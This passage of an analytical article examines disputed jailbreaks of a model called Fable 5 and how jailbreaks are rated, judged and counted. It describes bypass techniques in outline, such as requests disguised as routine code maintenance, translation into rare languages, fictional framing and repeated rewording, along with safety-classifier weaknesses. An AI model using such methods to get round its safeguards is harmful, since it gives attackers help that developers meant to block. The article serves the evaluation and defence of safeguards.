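The comparison shows that weaker models can match what Fable 5 did with the code Amazon chose, but it leaves open the more important question of what Fable 5 would do with harder code under the same technique. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, built a full working exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. The weaker models are therefore a fair comparison if the technique worked only for simple requests that looked defensive, as Anthropic maintains, but not if it would also have worked on difficult code that nobody had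 examined before. Trials on harder targets would settle the matter, but neither company has published any.

Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, is the only outsider known to have reviewed it and commented publicly. She said the researchers had used a technique that defenders use, and that this did not amount to a jailbreak. She called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

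Anthropic called the technique a bypass, a word it said it uses as a synonym for "jailbreak", and placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in its "minor" category. It meant that the technique had only reached into a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. But in a caption in the same post, Anthropic gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, a category it separates from the margin. On that reading, Amazon's researchers got somewhat further into the safeguards than the word "margin" suggests.

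### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already accepted many false alarms at launch, when it set a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.

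The 99 per cent figure measures resistance to one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. It helps answer the government's demand for a fix, but it does not show how well the classifier would block a different technique. Anthropic does not give the number of cases or say how much it varied the wording, even though Pliny has claimed that small changes can make a patched prompt work again.

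Anthropic writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of it. If that account is fair, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had failed to stop Amazon's technique, and the department had still imposed export controls.

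The government's later decisions suggest it was satisfied. It approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. Officials may have relented because of the new classifier, the test results, Anthropic's promises or some combination of these.

Those promises included giving government officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to test both before a broad release. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with several companies, including Amazon.

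### Which claims held up

The table compares Anthropic's claims with the two reports. The comparison assumes that Anthropic described Amazon's findings accurately, because there is no other detailed account of them.

| Anthropic's claim | Where | Against Pliny's posts | Against Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Launch post | Holds: the posts do not show a method that removes the safeguards | Holds: the technique unblocked one kind of behaviour |
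| Breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible | Card | Probably holds: no harmful cyber task shown | Holds for complete attacks, but not for borderline requests |
| The classifiers should withstand several days of attack by top experts | Card | Unclear | Holds only if a narrow jailbreak does not count |
| The classifiers prevent any progress on cyber evaluations | Launch post | Not tested | Not tested: the evaluations involved no attempts to evade the safeguards |
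| Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even with 30 public techniques | Launch post and card | Holds as a record of that test | Holds as a record of that test |
| The disclosed jailbreaks gave no help specific to Mythos-class models | Statement of 12 June | Holds if the outputs were general information | Holds for the published results, untested on harder code |

The claim about universal jailbreaks still holds, partly because Anthropic defined the term strictly. In a footnote to the launch post, it defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were not present. Neither Pliny nor Amazon showed anything close to that. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

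The expectation that the classifiers would hold up for several days is harder to defend. Jassy raised his concerns two days after the release, although Amazon may have started work earlier. Before the release, the UK institute had needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. Anthropic did not define what holding up meant. The next sentence in the card is about universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic probably meant only those, but many readers would have expected the classifiers to resist a narrow jailbreak for several days too.

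The phrase "extremely difficult" misled readers in a similar way. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests, but not that it would regard a bypass of the overcautious part as minor. Readers could reasonably have assumed that it would be extremely difficult to get Fable 5 to do anything the classifiers were set to block. Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers with a request that looked like routine code maintenance.

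The claim that the classifiers prevent "any progress" on cyber tasks was the most likely to mislead. Anthropic noted under its graph that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in these evaluations, so it had measured how the classifiers treat open requests. Even then, the classifiers can be slow to block. On ExploitBench, a separate test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker might have gained something useful by then, though Anthropic does not report how far Fable 5 had got.

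In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic replaced the 1,000 hours with a larger and vaguer figure, saying that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own teams had red-teamed Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". The bounty and the outside testers' hours in the card account for only part of this. Anthropic gave no breakdown, but the rest presumably came from its own staff and the US government.

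Critics overstated their case too. Pliny's word "liberated" implies that the safeguards no longer worked, and Schneier on Security said the model's restriction had been bypassed. Amazon's technique did get past a classifier, but the published evidence shows this for only one kind of request, and Anthropic says eight other models could match the results.

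## When does a bypass count as a failure of the safeguards?

Pliny and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5 partly because they meant different things by a broken safeguard. People who announce, judge or dispute jailbreaks use at least four standards for failure, and the same model's answer can fail one standard but not another.

### Four standards

Under the policy standard, any answer that the developer's rules forbid is a failure. Kumari reports that Microsoft uses a similarly broad definition, in which a jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, and how much the failure matters depends on what the safeguards were for. MLCommons applies the policy standard when it grades a model's answers under attack with the same rubric it uses in its ordinary safety test. The standard is easy to apply, but an explicit song lyric and a nerve gas recipe each count as one failure.

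Under the quality standard, the answer must also be specific and correct. StrongREJECT comes close to this, but its judge rates how convincing an answer is, and a convincing answer can be wrong. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, gives the judge four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, so the judge checks for particular content instead of giving an overall impression. Each prompt also has a harmless version to test whether a model refuses too much.

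Under the uplift standard, a bypass counts as a failure only if the answer gives someone more help towards causing harm than other available tools would. Anthropic relied on this standard when it said that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. It is the hardest standard to apply because it also requires testing the alternatives.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. In a past bug bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, according to BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI*.

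### The standards applied to one example

The invented model must never give away the ending of a novel, but a user gets round the rule by asking for a poem about the last chapter of Jane Austen's *Emma*. The table shows which responses would count as a failure of the safeguards.

| What the user gets | Policy | Quality | Uplift | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that things end well for Emma | Yes | No | No | No |
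| The fact that Emma marries Mr Knightley | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The full ending of one unpublished novel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The ending of any published novel, with the same form of words | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A model that breaks its rule by revealing how *Emma* ends gives the user nothing new, because anyone can look that up. Revealing an unpublished ending is different, because the user had no other way to get it.

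The last two rows show that the standards do not form a scale from weak to strong, because a narrow jailbreak can give real uplift while a universal one gives none. The universal method in the last row might also work on unpublished novels, but someone would have to test it to find out.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which applies only to cybersecurity. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale combines uplift and universality with two measures of how soon a jailbreak could become a practical problem. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic.

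| Criterion | What it rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
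| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a level: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

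For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if a single output is very dangerous, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with another one.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an example from common tutorials on SQL injection, a long-known way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0.

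Anthropic also imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour rates CJS-0.

Amazon's technique would probably also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that eight other models could reproduce the exploit. That rating would depend on a single judgement about capability gain.

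The discoverability score depends partly on whether the finder publishes the method. A working method that Pliny posts on X gets the maximum score, while the same method reported in confidence by a trusted tester gets zero. That makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond, since people can use a public method immediately. But it makes the scale a poor measure of robustness, because the safeguards are equally weak in both cases.

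The Fable 5.1 card is the only later card known to use the scale's language. In it, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means what it meant in July, the statement rules out only CJS-4 and would still be true if Anthropic knew of several jailbreaks rated High. Methods that trusted testers report in confidence are also less likely to reach Critical, because they start with no points for discoverability. A count of jailbreaks at each level would be much more informative.

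Anthropic also uses the scale for reports to its HackerOne programme, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). Chema Alonso, the Spanish security researcher who wrote it, saw this as a sign that companies now took jailbreaks more seriously, but noted that OpenAI's bug bounty for ChatGPT still excluded them.

### Who does the grading

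Anthropic is judging failures of its own product. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's response, calls the four criteria "a solid foundation" but warns that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility. The author would prefer a neutral owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, but is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome.

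Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* was also wary of Anthropic's ambitions but agreed that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most.

Anthropic can reply that it published the criteria so that others can apply them, and that it is drafting the scale with Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass. The rule against lowering a score also offers some protection, but it only prevents a developer from reducing the total afterwards. The developer still chooses the capability-gain score, and a zero on that score ends the assessment. Outsiders can check that choice only if they can see the jailbreak, and Amazon's report is still private.

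A developer may also never hear about some jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for such weaknesses. If the argument is right, even a perfectly fair grader would have an incomplete list of jailbreaks to assess.

CNAS proposed a different arrangement on 26 June, before Anthropic announced its criteria. Government testers from CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They would rate its universality, the danger of the resulting content, how many people could obtain the method, and its "depth", meaning whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself.

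Government grading would remove the developer's conflict of interest, though the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute. It might not be more open. Semafor's *View* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details of a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of leading models.

### "Available elsewhere"

The capability-gain score falls as other models improve, so developers will find it easier over time to describe a bypass as harmless. This is reasonable for a single jailbreak, because fixing it will not stop an attack if the jailbroken model gives the attacker only what a free scanner provides.

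This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it. Suppose five models can all find a certain kind of software flaw once someone gets past their safeguards. Each developer could score a bypass of its own model as zero because the other four models offer the same help. Attackers would still have five sources of help, and no developer would have a serious failure on record.

The least protected models could also set the baseline for judging the rest. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with publicly available tools and "widely available models", but it is unclear whether those models include a rival's jailbroken model. If so, poor safeguards at one company would make failures at another look less serious.

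Assessors could reduce the problem by dating each score and listing the tools they compared. Otherwise, a fall in severe jailbreaks over several years could mean that safeguards had improved or only that other models had caught up.

### Harm without uplift

Some text, such as a threat or a defamatory letter, harms its target even though anyone could have written it without a model. The explicit lyrics that Pliny got from GPT-4o gave nobody a new capability, but OpenAI had restricted them, so the safeguard still failed.

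Anthropic can fairly reply that its scale is for cybersecurity, where the main danger is that attackers gain new abilities, and that separate classifiers block some of the related activities that its cyber classifiers leave out. But that narrow scope also limits what the company can claim from the ratings. A jailbreak rated CJS-0 may still break Anthropic's usage policy, and the absence of a Critical jailbreak is little evidence that the safeguards block harassment or hate speech.

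Critics also object that the score ignores where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in an AI agent with access to a company's live systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute had listed this as an open question in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

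A developer cannot know every customer's set-up, so it may have to publish a general score and leave customers to adjust it. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will, because few organisations adjusted CVSS scores. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using those scores to set its deadlines for fixing software flaws and now uses a decision framework based on more of the circumstances.

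### Who has taken up the scale

The clearest sign of adoption is version 1.0 of the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026. Tom's Hardware called it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had helped write it.

The forum also rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each from zero to three and adds the scores to reach a rating from low to critical. Its baseline also moves as other tools improve. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds nothing new cannot rate highly just because it is easy to find. The highest capability gain score means the jailbroken model performs cyberattacks about as well as a model without safeguards.

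The forum says that a jailbreak scored zero is not necessarily harmless, and that the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies. This answers part of the objection about harm without uplift, and goes further than Anthropic's label for the lowest level, "None". The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. No government or independent standards body appears to have adopted either version.

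A jailbreak's rating depends heavily on the choice of criteria, as a rival scale shows. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of vendors affected (weighted 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of subjects a method works on (0.3) and how faithfully the answers meet the request (0.3). In 0DIN's own example, a method affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80 per cent fidelity. It scores 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points on the four criteria, for a total of 6.95 out of ten.

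0DIN's formula has no term for uplift, so a method could get 6.95 out of 10 from 0DIN and CJS-0 from Anthropic if an attacker could easily find everything in the answers elsewhere.

### Mistakes by the judges

Whatever the standard, large tests usually use another AI model to decide which answers count as failures. Its mistakes can make the safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran a yes-or-no jailbreak judge on four small open-weight models' answers to harmless prompts. Although there was no attack, the judge reported a successful one for 61 to 70 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate it reported was almost exactly the share of requests that the model had not refused. The judge was mostly detecting whether the model had answered, so the researchers discarded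 every attack success rate they had measured with it.

With such a judge, a security firm could announce an alarming figure for a new flagship model that had given only vague or harmless replies. This is one reason it matters that SPLX did not say who judged the answers in its test of GPT-5.

A separate judge in the same study made models look safer because Zhang and colleagues told it to count an answer that only repeated the request as a refusal. Some models repeated the request when the researchers disguised it by swapping characters, so a copied request could count as a refusal. Two annotators checked a sample of these "refusals" and attributed 63 and 49 per cent of them to repetition or irrelevance.

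The researchers also found that a high refusal rate can come from a model that no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In plain text, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 92 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones on similar themes. When the researchers disguised the requests, the model refused 99 of each, which would look like an improvement in a test with only harmful prompts. The main comparison covers one kind of disguise and models far smaller than any flagship, so the numbers don't carry over to closed products. Developers can still make the same mistakes in their own tests.

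Of the twelve measurement faults that Zhang and colleagues found in their work, six made models look safer and one exaggerated attacks. They argue that a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and that people are unlikely to look for a fault when the result is good. This applies to developers checking their own system cards. Security firms and jailbreakers have the opposite incentive, because a successful bypass makes a better announcement, even if the success is false.

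In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied how much the choice of judge changes a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three judges. The first counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a large language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

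For attacks that translated requests into little-used languages, the results were:

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 | 2.7% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least effective according to the last. The researchers read the 50 final answers selected for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

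The language-model judge was not always the strictest. It scored an attack based on fictional scenarios at 37.3 per cent success, while the trained classifier scored it at zero. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human grades, so they could not say which judge was right in such cases.

The number of tries also mattered. On one model, the fiction attack succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25 answers. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers per request, the fiction attack succeeded on 66 per cent and the rewriting attack on 16 per cent. They had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

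The researchers then gave Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any attack. In the main test, which used a single answer per request, all three judges had given these plain requests a success rate of zero. With 100 answers, every request produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase, but some of these replies were incoherent. The language-model judge found a harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42 per cent.

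The models were old or small, the test set was short, and the researchers did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the language-model judge. The results are therefore weak evidence about how easy it is to jailbreak a 2026 flagship, but better evidence that an attack success rate means little unless its publisher also names the judge and the number of attempts.

### Do developers apply the same standard to themselves?

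Developers use the policy standard for many of the refusal rates in their system cards. Anthropic, for example, counted every harmful answer against Claude Opus 4.1, even if the information was available in a library. It applied a looser standard to Pliny's Fable 5 outputs, which it said contained only general information from public sources.

That difference does not favour Anthropic's refusal rate, but it creates a consistency problem, because refusing a question should count for little if answering it with public information is not a real failure. A developer that judged its system card results by uplift would have to remove such questions from the test. Outsiders cannot see the prompts, so they cannot tell how many questions would remain.

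Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent for its new classifier has a similar problem. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, the figure measures protection against very little by the uplift standard.

For their most prominent red-teaming claims, developers prefer standards that are harder for an attacker to meet. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 led with the absence of universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI singled out the few biology jailbreaks of GPT-5 that it judged useful for weapons development. These judgements about danger may be sound, but each developer was assessing its own product.

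Developers sometimes acknowledge errors by their graders. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported in 2025 that Anthropic acknowledged the grading of its classifier tests could err in both directions. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures to its graders. OpenAI could also check a sample of the passes by hand, since a lenient grader would raise the published score without anyone noticing.

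Jailbreakers also use shifting standards. Pliny's word "liberated" suggests a universal jailbreak, though the posts about Fable 5 may show only policy violations. AIM Intelligence called Gemini 3 Pro's smallpox answer "practical", which is a claim about the answer's quality and perhaps about uplift.

The policy standard is reasonable for testing a model's training, and the uplift standard is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, as long as whoever publishes the result says which one applies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating what counts as a success, the score needed, and whether a rate counts individual answers or requests with at least one successful answer. OpenAI defines most of this for the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. None of the launch-day claims about GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 included all three.

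## Can a refusal rate near 100 per cent and a same-day jailbreak both be true?

Both can be true, because a refusal rate is an average over a set of requests that the developer chose, while a jailbreak shows that at least one input gets a harmful answer. That input may not resemble anything in the set. Even within the set, a model that refuses 99.5 per cent of requests still answers one in 200.

### What one break can refute

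Red-teamers can look for examples of bad behaviour, or they can estimate how often it happens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the first a type of "existence proof". The second produces a rate, which depends partly on how testers count successes.

Many system card figures are based on one answer per request, while a launch-day jailbreak is announced after an unknown number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an academic comparison of two attacks, where one scored 31 per cent with a single answer per request and the other scored 89 per cent with the best of 392 answers. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

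The table shows what a single genuine break does to the kinds of claim that developers make, or that readers think they have made.

| Claim | Does one break refute it? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak of this model exists | Yes | Any genuine jailbreak |
| No universal jailbreak exists | Only if the break is universal | One universal jailbreak |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | No | Evidence that they did find one in those hours |
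| 99.5 per cent of answers on this set were safe | No | A repeat of the test, or a regrading of the answers, with a clearly different result |
| The new classifier blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases | No | Many trials of the technique, with more than 1 per cent succeeding |
| The new model resists jailbreaks better than the old one | No | The same test on both models, with the opposite result |

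Developers rarely make either of the first two claims. At Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic claimed only that 1,000 hours of searching had found no universal jailbreak. If someone found one later, the claim would still be true, but it would no longer be much reason for confidence because the search would have turned out to be too short.

A screenshot of one harmful answer also doesn't show that a method works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on chance in jailbreak tests, distinguishes requests on which at least one attempt succeeds from those on which every attempt does. If a method works half the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97 per cent of the time, but all five will succeed only 3 per cent of the time.

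### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects any other. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a refusal rate of 99.5 per cent (p = 0.005), the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 200 attempts and 99 per cent after 1,000. It reaches 50 per cent after 139 attempts. The table gives this chance for three refusal rates.

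| Attempts | Refusal rate 99% | Refusal rate 99.5% | Refusal rate 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Raising a refusal rate from 99.5 to 99.99 per cent means an attacker needs about 50 times as many attempts. A high refusal rate is therefore worthwhile for developers, even though it cannot prevent every jailbreak.

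If each of n attempts has probability p of success, the expected number of successes is n times p. People sometimes mistake this for the chance of at least one success. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully. They correctly say that this produces one harmful answer a day on average, but their formula also sets the probability of at least one equal to 1. That probability is about 63 per cent, because some days bring none and others several.

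Angell and colleagues also tested repeated attempts on five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

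Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes, which accumulate over repeated attempts just as the model's failures do. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests after 10,000 answers to each. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, since it flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes on other models.

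### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier to get through than others. If a model always answers one of 200 test requests and never answers the other 199, its refusal rate is 99.5 per cent. Repeating one of those 199 a thousand times will never work, but trying all 200 once is certain to. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on any request or always on a few.

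Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how much these differences matter. They gave each request its own probability of success and described the spread of probabilities with a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken is approximately:

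C × N^(−α)

C and α come from fitting the curve to a small test. If an attack has broken 40 per cent of requests after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share from 60 per cent to about 24 per cent. If every request had the same probability of success, the same increase would leave less than 1 per cent unbroken. A few hard-to-break requests therefore make a model look far more robust at high attempt counts than the simple formula predicts.

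A tester can also make the opposite mistake by estimating each request's success rate from a small test and putting it into the simple formula. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the formula predicts that every later attempt will fail too, although the true success rate may be one in 500. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the simple approach was wrong by an average of 12.04 percentage points, and their method by 1.66.

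They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the text did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Their method assumes that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, and the fitted values apply only to the attack, model, judge and requests they tested.

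People who attack a model on launch day look at each reply, drop what failed and build on anything that partly worked, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose an attacker starts with a success rate of 0.5 per cent and, after 50 attempts, has learned enough to find a wording that works 20 per cent of the time. After ten more attempts with that wording, the chance of at least one success across all 60 is about 92 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for 60 independent attempts at the original rate.

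Simply rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to deceive the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the most effective rewording. An attacker who finds such a wording can keep using it and can share it with others, who may then succeed on their first try.

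Dependence between attempts can also work against the attacker. A thousand variations on an idea that the classifier detects may be little more useful than one attempt, and a developer that notices the failures can close the account. The formula can therefore give too high or too low an answer for a real attacker, so it is best used as a rough guide to why rare failures turn up when attackers make many attempts.

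### What zero successes prove

When testers report that all n attempts failed, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The usual upper limit on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which n failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

By this rule, the 2,000 failed submissions to Anthropic's private bug bounty on Fable 5 are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15 per cent. For the public bounty on Opus 4.8, where about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, the upper limit is about three in 100,000. If the true rate were at that limit, a second bounty of the same size would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

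The same calculation works for time. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the rate of discovery could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A few dozen skilled people could put in that much time over a new model's first weekend.

These limits are too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people made the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty and each tried variations of one idea. As a test of new ideas, the bounty would then amount to about 100 trials, and the upper limit would be 3 per cent. Anthropic reported the number of attempts but not the number of different methods.

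More seriously, the rule applies only to further attempts of the same kind. It works well in a drug trial, where patients do not try to produce side effects, but jailbreakers study earlier attempts and may have more skill, more time or a new method. If each of the 30 public techniques that failed against Fable 5 counts as one trial, about one in ten similar techniques could still work. Those failures put no limit on the success rate of newly invented techniques like those of the UK AI Security Institute.

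### How much a break should change one's mind

A jailbreak is strong evidence of weakness only if it would have been unlikely against a strong model. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration. Suppose a model is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy, and the probability that someone breaks it within a day is 0.99 if it is fragile and 0.90 if it is sturdy. The last column gives the probability that the model is fragile once the result is known.

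| What happens | Chance if fragile | Chance if sturdy | Probability that the model is fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks it within a day | 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Nobody breaks it within a day | 0.01 | 0.10 | 9% |
| One person gets past its weapons classifier within an hour | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |

The first row gives the chance after an ordinary launch-day break as 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52 per cent, so someone who started at 50 per cent should barely change their estimate. A day without a break would be much more informative, but only if many people had access to the model and a success would have become public. Neither condition clearly held for GPT-6 Astra.

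The third row is stronger evidence of weakness because a robust model would seldom fail in that way. Models that can all be jailbroken eventually can still differ in how much time, skill and money a jailbreak takes, and in which subjects it works on. The explicit lyrics Pliny got from GPT-4o are weak evidence about its other safeguards if nearly every model of the time would have written something similar under adversarial prompting.

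Suppose a developer's system card reports a refusal rate of 99.5 per cent against a certain kind of attack, and a sceptic thinks the true rate is 95 per cent. A jailbreak within 1,000 independent attempts would not help settle the disagreement, because success would be almost certain at either rate. If the jailbreaker had planned only 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent at the developer's rate and 64 per cent at the sceptic's, so a success would favour the sceptic's figure by a factor of almost seven.

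The number of attempts therefore determines how much a break counts against a published rate. None of the security firms that claimed early breaks of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 said how many attempts it made. Tenable reported asking four questions, but that count covers only its successful conversation.

### The failures that nobody posts

A successful jailbreaker's honest count of attempts can mislead, because people who fail have little reason to post theirs. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in 2,000 attempts, and 500 people make 20 attempts each on launch day. Each person has about a 1 per cent chance of success, so about five will probably succeed. Those five can truthfully post that it took them no more than 20 tries. Readers who see only those posts would infer a success rate of at least 5 per cent, 100 times the true rate.

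The time to the first break has the same problem, because it depends partly on how many people are trying. If each of 100 people would need 100 hours on average, and the breaks come at random, the first arrives after about one hour on average. With 1,000 people, it would take about six minutes. A popular model from a famous developer attracts more people trying to break it, so first-break times can be compared fairly only if similar numbers of people with similar skills worked on each model.

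Security firms select results too. A firm that attacks a new flagship and fails has little to put in a press release.

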